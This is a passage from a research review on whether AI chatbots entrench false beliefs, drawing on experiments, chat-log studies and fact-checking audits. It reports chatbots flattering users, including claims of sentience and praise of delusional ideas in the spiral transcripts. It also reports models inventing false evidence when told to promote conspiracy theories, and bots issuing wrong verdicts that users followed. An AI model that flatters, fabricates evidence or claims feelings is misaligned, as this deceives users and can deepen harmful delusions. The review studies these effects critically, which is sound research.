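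This trial is the best available evidence on whether flattery builds up with repetition, and it shows no spiral, but it was a weak test. Each conversation started with a blank history, which removed the influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages, an effect Mehta and colleagues found in the logs of delusional users. People could also change topics between sessions, whereas the models of spirals follow many rounds on a single claim.

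Where people would look for advice did change. By the end, users of the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to consult it as to consult close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In the chatbot models, naive users need outside evidence to correct their beliefs, so a shift in whom people ask could do more damage over time than any single flattering answer.

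In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, sycophantic advice brought opposing views closer together. The experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, and its result contradicted most predictions in their survey of experts. The AI gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but people may already know the arguments for their own side and so learn more from the few against it.

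### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The Decoder reported that belief among the 2,190 believers in the study fell by about a fifth after three rounds of conversation and was no higher two months later.

The same skill might promote falsehoods just as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The researchers checked the theories and found that 91% were false.

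The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o, one of them with its safeguards removed. The fourth used leading models of the time. The AI was allowed to invent evidence except where the table lists a truthfulness instruction.

| AI model | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
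| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with a truthfulness instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

With the first two versions of GPT-4o, promoting a theory and debunking it moved average belief by about the same amount, but large individual shifts were more often toward the truth. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

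If we treat the ratings as probabilities, we can compare these shifts with the signals in the earlier example. In the first study, promotion raised average belief from about 54% to 68%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.8, or one and a half positive signals. But the AI made about 13 checkable claims per conversation, and someone who counted each as an independent positive signal would have ended up more than 99% sure. People therefore discounted the AI's case heavily, but not enough, since the AI had invented much of it to persuade them.

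The truthfulness instruction required the AI to use only accurate arguments while still trying to persuade. It weakened promotion by nearly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI did not promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory while laying out the facts. In the remaining conversations, promotion kept 64% of its earlier effect. Accurate claims can mislead when an AI picks them to suit a conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two studies, promotion raised belief by about 11 points.

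A fourth model in the final study, GPT-5.2, received the same instructions as the others but mostly refused to promote the theories. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. How far an AI will go in promoting falsehoods on request therefore depends on how its developer built it.

Debunking and promotion had less equal effects on people's willingness to pass on what they had heard. In the final study, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After promotion, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points with any model. Nobody published their posts, but if real posts follow the same pattern, corrections would spread from person to person more readily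 than the falsehoods.

### How long the changes last

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues then tried to correct the false beliefs people had just acquired. They told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI might have used false information. Each person then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had read the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

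It makes sense for belief to end up lower than it began. If an AI had to invent evidence to make a good case for a theory, that suggests there was little real evidence for it.

This reversal is direct and encouraging evidence that a false belief does not resist correction when an AI has only just created it. But a stable error is one that survives more evidence of the usual kind, and people are not usually warned that a source may have deceived them and then given a point-by-point rebuttal. The correction also arrived within minutes, before people could repeat the belief to friends or connect it to their other beliefs. And the experiment does not show whether they were responding to the quality of the rebuttal or siding with whichever AI had spoken last. One way to find out would be to let the promoting AI reply to the rebuttal.

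Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether talking to an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories within days of two events, when little was known. The events were the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). In both cases, the debunking conversation lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a plain list of the known facts did.

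The researchers then asked some of the same people about later events, and the results so far suggest that debunking sometimes carries over to new subjects. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. About a month after the Kirk experiment, 872 people returned to answer questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier debunking made no difference to their conspiracy beliefs about the attack (−0.5 points), though it slightly lowered their belief in conspiracies in general (−3.3 points).

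The evidence on how long belief changes last is lopsided. The 2024 study shows that a shift towards the accepted account can last two months, but it would be hard to justify an experiment that misled people and waited two months before correcting them.

### Fact-checkers with a political slant

In the conspiracy experiments, an AI argued for whatever side the researchers chose. An interpretive frame instead applies one rule to every claim. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran the closest test of this in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*. They built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles. The other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles.

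In two experiments with 705 Americans in total, each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated their trust again. Half the headlines were false. Everyone used two chatbots in the first experiment, each for four headlines, and chose one of the two in the second. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
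|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People partly resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines, but on true headlines they followed wrong verdicts as far as right ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the headlines the chatbots got wrong may have been harder to judge. Also, no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings could come from being asked again.

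Users whose chatbot took the opposing political side changed their trust in headlines almost as much as users whose chatbot shared their politics. The paper by He and colleagues does not give separate averages for the two groups, but it reports a standard measure of how much their results overlap. In random pairs of users, one from each group, the user with the like-minded chatbot would show the larger rise in trust in a true headline only 11 percentage points more often than the smaller rise. For false headlines, the perceived political distance between user and chatbot had no detectable effect.

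The exception was true headlines that were far from the user's politics. For a headline four points from the user's position on a seven-point scale, the fitted equation for the first experiment implies that a chatbot also four points from the user raises trust by about 0.4 less than one that shares the user's position. This reduction is a little under half the usual effect, so most users would still move toward the verdict.

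These results suggest that people would accept verdicts from a shared frame even if they could see its slant. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a frame is badly wrong or when frames seriously disagree about the facts. Both chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and both judged most headlines correctly. The left-leaning one was right about 88–91% of the time and the right-leaning one about 80–91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true.

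High accuracy also offers limited protection against lasting error. The chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts when different people asked about the same headline, so if a whole society used one of them, nearly everyone would be wrong about the same 10–20% of headlines, and asking again would not help. Using different fact-checkers might prevent everyone from sharing the same errors, but liberals and conservatives could still each share errors within their own group. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

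In an older experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 headlines to 2,159 people, some of whom also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones, and was unsure about most of the rest. Its fact-checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false, whereas human fact-checks improved it by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by 13 points. Newer chatbots make far fewer mistakes, but users still follow them when they are wrong.

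### Picking up an AI's bias

People can also learn an AI's habits of judgement and apply them to cases it has not yet judged. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people glanced at arrays of 12 faces and judged whether each array was on average more happy or more sad. Half the arrays were more sad, but people judged them more sad 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these judgements classified arrays as more sad 65% of the time.

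The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it classified every array as sad. When a learner has little evidence to go on, its best guess is to follow even a small bias in the data. If this also holds for larger models, we should expect the most exaggeration on disputed questions.

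A new group of people then judged 300 arrays, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers gradually moved toward the network's, with the share of "sad" answers rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. The AI's more consistent bias and the label "AI" both contributed to the difference.

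In a separate task, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was heading right, alongside an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high. Over five blocks, working with it made their own estimates about 5 points too high on average. An accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate. When people used both kinds, the two influenced them equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

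The faces experiment comes closest to reproducing the feedback loop in Qiu and colleagues' model in a laboratory. After one turn of the loop, a bias of 3 points in the first group had become a bias of 11 points in the second. Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the second group's judgements, so we don't know whether another turn would have increased the bias further. People who judged faces without an AI lost most of their initial bias as they continued, which suggests that the acquired bias might also fade once the AI is removed.

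### From one conversation to a society

In the chatbot models, whether an error lasts depends on what happens to people who are already almost certain of it. These experiments rarely observe such people in ordinary conversations. Costello and colleagues limited their promotion studies to people who rated their theory between 25 and 75. The 2024 study recruited believers, but gave them an AI that was trying to change their minds. To find out where people's beliefs end up, researchers would need to follow committed believers who discuss the same claim with an ordinary chatbot for months, including some who later stop using it to discuss the claim.

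Most experiments also study people one at a time. Participants' beliefs do not influence the AI or spread to friends, so a small average effect could grow or shrink in a real population. In the version of Qiu and colleagues' model with a slanted AI, feedback between the AI and its users can multiply the slant more than fourfold. A study of isolated users would not detect this amplification, or any protection that comes from people being more willing to share corrections than conspiracy theories.

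Finally, researchers usually decide which source people hear, but many people prefer one that agrees with them when they can choose. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Yet the people in the three-week trial kept talking to friends and reading the news as usual, and their certainty did not grow. A proper test of lock-in would assign the same AI to whole communities, let their members talk to one another and to outsiders, and keep measuring their beliefs after taking the AI away.

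## Records of AI use and of AI fact-checking

Records of ordinary AI use span months and cover people who chose their own AI and their own questions, so they are better suited than short experiments to finding a feedback loop or a lasting error. But most show what people typed rather than what they came to believe.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem gives the conditions for lock-in, also looked for signs of their feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users of a website mirroring ChatGPT. The conversations span a year and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If an AI absorbs its users' ideas and repeats them back, those ideas should grow more alike, so the researchers measured the variety of ideas in users' messages.

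They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters nearer the root. To measure the diversity of a set of messages, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number in that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

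Completely unrelated concepts score 1 and identical ones score 0. The main analysis covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, and leaves out messages that looked automated.

Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues counted all concepts, diversity fell with both models. People may have used the two models for different kinds of task, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

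The second test checked whether the trend in diversity bent suddenly when a new version of a model replaced the old one. Most other influences, such as a change in who visits the site, act gradually, so a sudden bend would suggest that the update caused it. For value-laden concepts, the trend bent downwards at all three updates with enough data. With other measures of diversity, the result for the last GPT-3.5 update was unclear.

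A bend in the diversity trend could also appear because an update attracted different people. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared messages from each of the most active 1% of users before and after updates. All six measures of diversity fell, but only two declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops occurred. An update that makes a model better at some task could also change what the same person asks about.

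Even a clear fall in diversity would be weak evidence of false beliefs, because people mostly send chatbots questions and tasks. Someone who asks about abortion law every day before an election lowers the diversity of their messages without changing their mind. The measure is also very sensitive to repetition. If one pair of concepts in a thousand is identical and all the others are unrelated, the score falls to about 0.45.

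A loss of diversity in beliefs isn't necessarily bad, since people who learn the truth also come to agree. A population divided among twenty conspiracy theories would score higher on diversity than one that accepted the correct explanation. To detect lock-in, researchers would need to ask the same people questions with known answers before and after the AI they use learns from them.

### Transcripts of delusional spirals

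*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts in which false beliefs are much easier to see. The transcripts contain 391,562 messages from 19 people, or about 20,000 per person. Nine of the logs involve pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involve discussions of AI sentience. Some users thought they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes ruined relationships and careers among the consequences, and one participant died by suicide.

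Moore and colleagues found these people through a survey that sought volunteers harmed by chatbots, and through the Human Line Project, an organisation that supports them. Journalists referred others after investigating their stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They state that the sample is not representative, and we can't use it to estimate how common such spirals are or how often the same chatbot behaviour does no harm.

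The selection may also make it hard to tell how spirals end. Most people who volunteer as victims of a delusion have presumably stopped believing it, at least in part. Those who still believe it would have little reason to come forward, although relatives supplied some of the logs. So the transcripts show that a false belief can last through months of conversation, but not how often it becomes permanent.

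An AI model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time in a test sample. Signs of sycophancy appeared in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). This figure includes messages that merely summarise what the user has said, so it is not an estimate of π, the sycophancy rate in the chatbot models. In a narrower, more informative category, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, for example by describing an idea as worth billions of dollars.

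The median conversation was short, at 14 messages, or about seven exchanges. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, seven agreeable reports raise a naive user's confidence from 50% to only 94%. If real beliefs grew in a similar way, much of the growth must have carried over from one conversation to the next. Some users made this easier by devising coded messages to bring back "their" chatbot in a new session. One asked the chatbot to write such a message, then kept revising it and pasting it into new conversations.

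Most of the delusions were personal, which fits a chatbot that follows each user's lead. But all 19 people believed the chatbot was sentient. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot had claimed emotions or otherwise implied that it was sentient. Four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so many users may have picked up the same idea from one model. The shared belief may also reflect how the sample was selected, since people who think a chatbot is conscious make memorable news stories.

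### Two chatbots as referees

On the social network X, anyone can tag a chatbot beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. The chatbot replies publicly, giving everyone reading the thread an informal verdict. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok, the chatbot built into X, or to a bot run by the AI search company Perplexity. They made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

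People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. But Republicans who preferred Grok were not getting a fact-checker that favoured their side. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people have done in other studies.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated it true and the other false, and in the rest they differed less sharply. Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts:

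| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok bot and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity bot and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The last row shows that professional fact-checkers disagree with one another about a third of the time, so a bot as good as a professional would too. By that standard, the bots were worse than fact-checkers, but not dramatically. Versions of Grok accessed directly rather than through X agreed with fact-checkers about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another. Some of Grok's errors on X may therefore have come from how X deployed it rather than from limits in the underlying model.

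The two bots agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with people. If they shared a frame that people lacked, we would expect them to agree with each other more. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of posts and some of the disagreement may be random variation in the bots' answers.

Some of the bots' mistakes favoured false posts. In the same study, they rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that X users had judged misleading through the Community Notes system, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026).

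Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines. Naming Perplexity had no such effect.

Distrust of a source can therefore divide people who read the same verdict, just as different levels of trust in one advisor divided the earlier readers. Hiding the bot's name might reduce the division, but it would also remove information readers need to judge how reliable the bot is.

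### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes takes a different approach to arbitration. Users write short notes, with sources, to add context to a misleading post, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note publicly only if it has enough support from people who usually disagree. Its algorithm predicts each rating roughly as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

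The algorithm estimates all these quantities from the ratings alone. It has no data on who is on the left or right, but the "leaning" it estimates closely follows political ideology. Support from only one side counts towards the note's leaning instead of its helpfulness.

For example, suppose three-quarters of raters are on the left and the rest are on the right. Everyone on the left and 20% of those on the right rate note A as helpful, so it has 80% support overall. Note B has 70% support on each side. A simple majority vote would favour A. The algorithm in effect draws a line through each note's ratings from left to right and takes the line's height at the political centre. That height is 60% for A and 70% for B, so B wins.

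This rule prevents a partisan majority from imposing its view, but it doesn't test whether a note is true. A true note could fail if one side rejects it. The rule also gives little protection against a frame that both sides share, since a falsehood they both accept could pass.

X now lets AI systems write notes too. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a system that searches the web and X for evidence, drafts a note and checks the draft's quality before posting it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

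| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings | 59.5 | 109.9 |
| X showed the note publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Final status "not helpful" | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X showed a smaller share of the AI's notes, but the comparison was uneven because AI writers can respond to a post only after enough users have flagged it. Their notes therefore tend to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when ratings are few. The last row of the table avoids this problem by counting only ratings from people who rated all the notes on a post. On that measure, the AI has a small but statistically significant lead.

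Li and Bakker emphasise that the AI's notes got better ratings than the human notes across the political spectrum. In their model, the advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 for right-leaning ones. The AI rarely did worse with either side, but their main equation implies that people well to the right preferred the human notes.

The AI's notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Human writers cited other posts on X in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI, which most often cited Reuters and Wikipedia. Reuters and Wikipedia are probably better sources on average, but if many AI writers used the same few sources, a mistake in one of them could reach many notes at once.

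### Fewer people writing notes

People began writing fewer notes at about the time X launched the Grok bot in March 2025. Indicator, a news site that covers online verification, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before the launch to project what would have happened without Grok. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly lower than projected.

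A projection from three months of data can't rule out other causes, and Indicator reports that Community Notes was already declining gently. Renault and colleagues also observed a substantial fall in notes but say their data don't show that Grok caused it. They suggest that people may treat chatbots as a substitute for notes.

AI writers have filled part of the gap. According to Indicator, their share of notes that raters found helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. If these notes are as good as Li and Bakker's, readers may not notice any loss.

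The loss would matter more if AI fact-checking depended on human work, as some evidence suggests. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which researchers gave AI models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, a team of professional fact-checkers. The best score was 0.90 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The summaries probably came close to giving the models the answers, but a chatbot with web access also checks a well-known rumour by looking up existing answers.

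This resembles the model in which good AI advice discourages people from producing the general knowledge that everyone relies on. Here, though, the AI's verdicts also depend on that knowledge, so they could get worse as people stopped checking claims themselves. The records cover too short a period to show whether this is happening.

### The accuracy checks of 2026

Two checks from August 2026 give very different impressions of how well chatbots handle false claims.

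Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was preparing to debunk. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models described fake pictures of a damaged Ryanair window and of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok and ChatGPT identified a fire in Glasgow as a scene from Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't give an error rate, so we can't tell whether 39 is high for the number of questions it asked.

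NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more favourable. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, to test six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. For each story, it asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

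The chatbots were also less likely than search engines to fail completely, even though the comparison favored search engines by counting a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both chatbots and search engines. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, but those from Microsoft's Bing usually didn't. Poor summaries could do more harm than poor chatbots because people see them without asking for an AI's opinion.

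Differences in timing and type of claim probably explain much of the contrast between the two checks. Full Fact asked its questions before its own article was available, and 27 of the 33 claims that models got wrong at that stage involved pictures or video. NPR asked about stories up to seven months old, using chatbots with web access. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is typical of breaking news.

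The two tests also used different versions of the chatbots. Full Fact accessed the models through developer channels. Google replied that these versions were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar objection and added that Full Fact had supplied links to posts rather than the images. NewsGuard entered the questions for NPR's test by hand, which is closer to how the public uses chatbots. Google also criticised NPR's test, saying people rarely ask such questions.

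In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. A year earlier they had refused to answer 31% of the time, but by August 2025 they had stopped refusing and begun to draw on unreliable websites. The 2026 figure is about a quarter, which includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. This suggests improvement, but the questions and scoring differed, and 15 stories are too few to measure the change precisely.

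Full Fact's newer report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers more ordinary questions. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics, and many of their answers were reliable. They typically erred by presenting old rules as current or by applying the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. The first is the kind of error Le found when models learn from copies in a changing world.

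### One frame, rival frames or ordinary correction

On 12 of the 33 claims with errors before publication in Full Fact's list, models from at least two companies gave the same wrong answer, such as accepting a fake image as real. On several others they were wrong in different ways. Grok said a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people fleeing Crimea, while a Gemini model said it showed the Burning Man festival in Nevada. The five models did not all make the same error on any of the 33 claims. Asking a second chatbot would therefore often have exposed a mistake, but might have confirmed it in about a third of these cases.

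Most of these shared errors do not seem to come from a lasting frame, because new evidence often removed them. After Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, every model that had been wrong corrected itself. Full Fact lists only five claims on which a model repeated its original error after publication. If it retested all 33 claims, about 85% had no repeated error. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested, continued to misdate a video of a protest march and to describe real footage of a market fire as AI-generated.

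The evidence that AI models present rival frames to different groups is stronger for language than for party. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found AI models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and attribute it to state influence over the text that models learn from. A model could therefore present different frames to different populations without anyone designing it to do so. The more positive answers are not necessarily false, but a reader who uses only one language would be unlikely to notice the difference.

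In a country with many independent outlets, the records mostly fit the ordinary pattern of correction, in which someone investigates a claim and publishes the result, and chatbots then improve their answers. This depends on people continuing to investigate and on chatbots treating their work as more reliable than the falsehood. NPR found that the chatbot Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story, so the second condition doesn't always hold.

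Correcting a chatbot also does not correct the beliefs of people who have already consulted it. If Grok gives someone a wrong answer about a fake picture on Sunday and its answer changes on Monday, that person is not notified. They may see a fact-check elsewhere or ask again, but the audits tracked only the chatbots' answers, so nobody knows how many people who received a wrong answer still believe it.

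## Institutions that decide what counts as true

In Full Fact's tests, chatbots usually corrected themselves after someone outside the AI companies had investigated a claim and published the result. An institution with the power to rule on what AI systems may say could speed up such corrections when it is right and block them when it is wrong.

### A standard for AI statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a stricter standard than people. They would have to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard ignores the speaker's motive and the harm done, because both are hard to establish. It also ignores whether the AI believes what it says, because a developer could get round a rule that demanded only honesty by building a system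 with convenient false beliefs.

In one version of the proposal, evaluators score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and so does a group of benchmark AI systems. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a sales bot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one band of it. The bot has been negligent if the evaluators give this claim 0.1 and the benchmark systems give it 0.2, but not if the truth came out only later and the benchmark systems would have given the claim 0.8 at the time.

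Evaluators could apply the standard before release, by certifying whole systems, and after release, by adjudicating statements that someone has challenged. Certification can miss rare falsehoods, since a system that produces one negligent falsehood per thousand answers has a 37% chance of answering a thousand test questions without any. Adjudicators work from real conversations, but only after the falsehood has reached somebody.

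Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the evaluators. A faction might appoint sympathetic judges. Later rulings might then rely on the early ones as precedents, or on AI systems that the same body had certified as truthful. They therefore want evaluators to treat many rulings as provisional and to base them on outside evidence rather than precedent.

They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, but note that this raises the risk that at least one will be captured. If each of five bodies independently had a 10% chance of capture, there would be a 41% chance of losing at least one but less than a 1% chance of losing a majority. But a government strong enough to capture one body could probably capture others, so the real protection would be weaker.

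### Credibility and truth

Evaluators can reward only what they believe to be true. In 1600, they would have certified an AI that recommended bleeding patients with a fever. Suppose evaluators are right about 95% of the statements they judge. They will mark an AI that always tells the truth wrong on the other 5%, so it will score lower than an AI that always repeats their opinion. Developers who train their systems to pass certification will end up with the second kind. All certified systems would then share the evaluators' mistakes, and asking a second one would not reveal them.

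An institution's mistakes could spread, because an AI that has to be consistent must also misstate any facts that contradict them. An AI that is banned from making false statements can also still mislead people with true ones, as the factual chatbot does in Chandra and colleagues' model. If certification made people trust AI more, they might be less alert to this.

Evans and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They would let an AI contradict the evaluators if it made this clear and did not sound too confident. The truthful AI in the example could then state the disputed 5% with a caveat. It would still express less confidence in those truths than they deserve, and users might take the caveat as a reason to doubt them.

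Users could also ask the AI, for example, whether a day of independent research would change their minds or whether an outside auditor would call the conversation misleading. If the AI answers truthfully, such questions can expose a one-sided choice of facts. But an auditor who shares the evaluators' mistake won't notice it.

The best reply is that having no standard may be worse, because some developers will then train AI to produce sales or clicks, which may have even less to do with truth than the evaluators' opinion does. Evans and colleagues doubt that competition would solve this, because customers can't detect every falsehood and much of the benefit of a trustworthy AI goes to people who didn't pay for it.

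The objection is therefore strong against a demanding standard that covers disputed questions, but weak against a ban on plain falsehoods, which evaluators seldom misjudge. However, a narrow standard may broaden over time, since Evans and colleagues expect the requirements to rise as AI improves.

### When an error sustains itself

Any arbiter will sometimes be wrong. Four conditions make it likely that a wrong verdict will last:

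1. People give its verdicts a fixed weight, whatever its record.
2. It judges the evidence against its own verdicts.
3. Sources that contradict it lose reach.
4. No outside outcome tests it.

An example with invented numbers shows how they interact. An arbiter rules that a true claim is false and renews the ruling every year. Readers treat each renewal as a new, independent ruling by an arbiter who is right 90% of the time, so they divide the odds that the claim is true by 9 each year. There are also 40 other signals about the claim each year, on average 24 supporting it and 16 opposing it. Because the supporting signals contradict the ruling, platforms show readers only half of them. Readers who don't correct for this filtering count 12 supporting signals and 16 opposing ones.

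| What changes | Yearly change in log odds for the truth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.8 |
| Readers stop counting renewals as new evidence | −1.6 |
| Contradicting sources regain their full reach | +1.0 |
| Both of the above | +3.2 |
| An independent panel reverses the ruling | +8.7 |
| Each year brings an outcome 100 times likelier if the claim is true | +0.8 |

If nothing changes, a reader who starts at even odds becomes 99% sure of the falsehood in just over a year. Discounting the renewals only slows this down, because the visible signals still favour the falsehood. They do so whenever contradicting sources lose more than a third of their reach, even for readers who ignore the arbiter. If those sources regain their full reach, the signals outweigh the annual ruling, and the reader becomes 99% sure of the truth in four to five years.

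Changing who reviews the ruling has the largest effect. Suppose the reviewer looks at each year's 40 signals and reverses the ruling if most are positive. An arbiter that mislabels a third of the positive signals as negative, like the relabelling advisor, would reverse its own ruling in about 7% of reviews. An independent panel that read the signals correctly would reverse it in about 87%, or 96% if it pooled two years of evidence. After a reversal, the weight of the verdict and the bias in reach both favour the truth.

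Outside outcomes help only if they are clear enough. To offset the other three conditions, an annual outcome has to be about 46 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Whether a bridge stands might meet this requirement, but a harvest probably would not, because it also depends on the weather.

Outcomes can also test the arbiter's other rulings. Suppose the arbiter is really right only 60% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds between 60% and 90% would need to see an average of about 15 rulings checked to become 99% sure of the lower figure. Five signals a year, rather than 27, would then be enough to offset each renewal. But this works only if readers adjust their trust to the arbiter's record, so publishing the record achieves little while the first condition holds.

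### What an accurate arbiter offers

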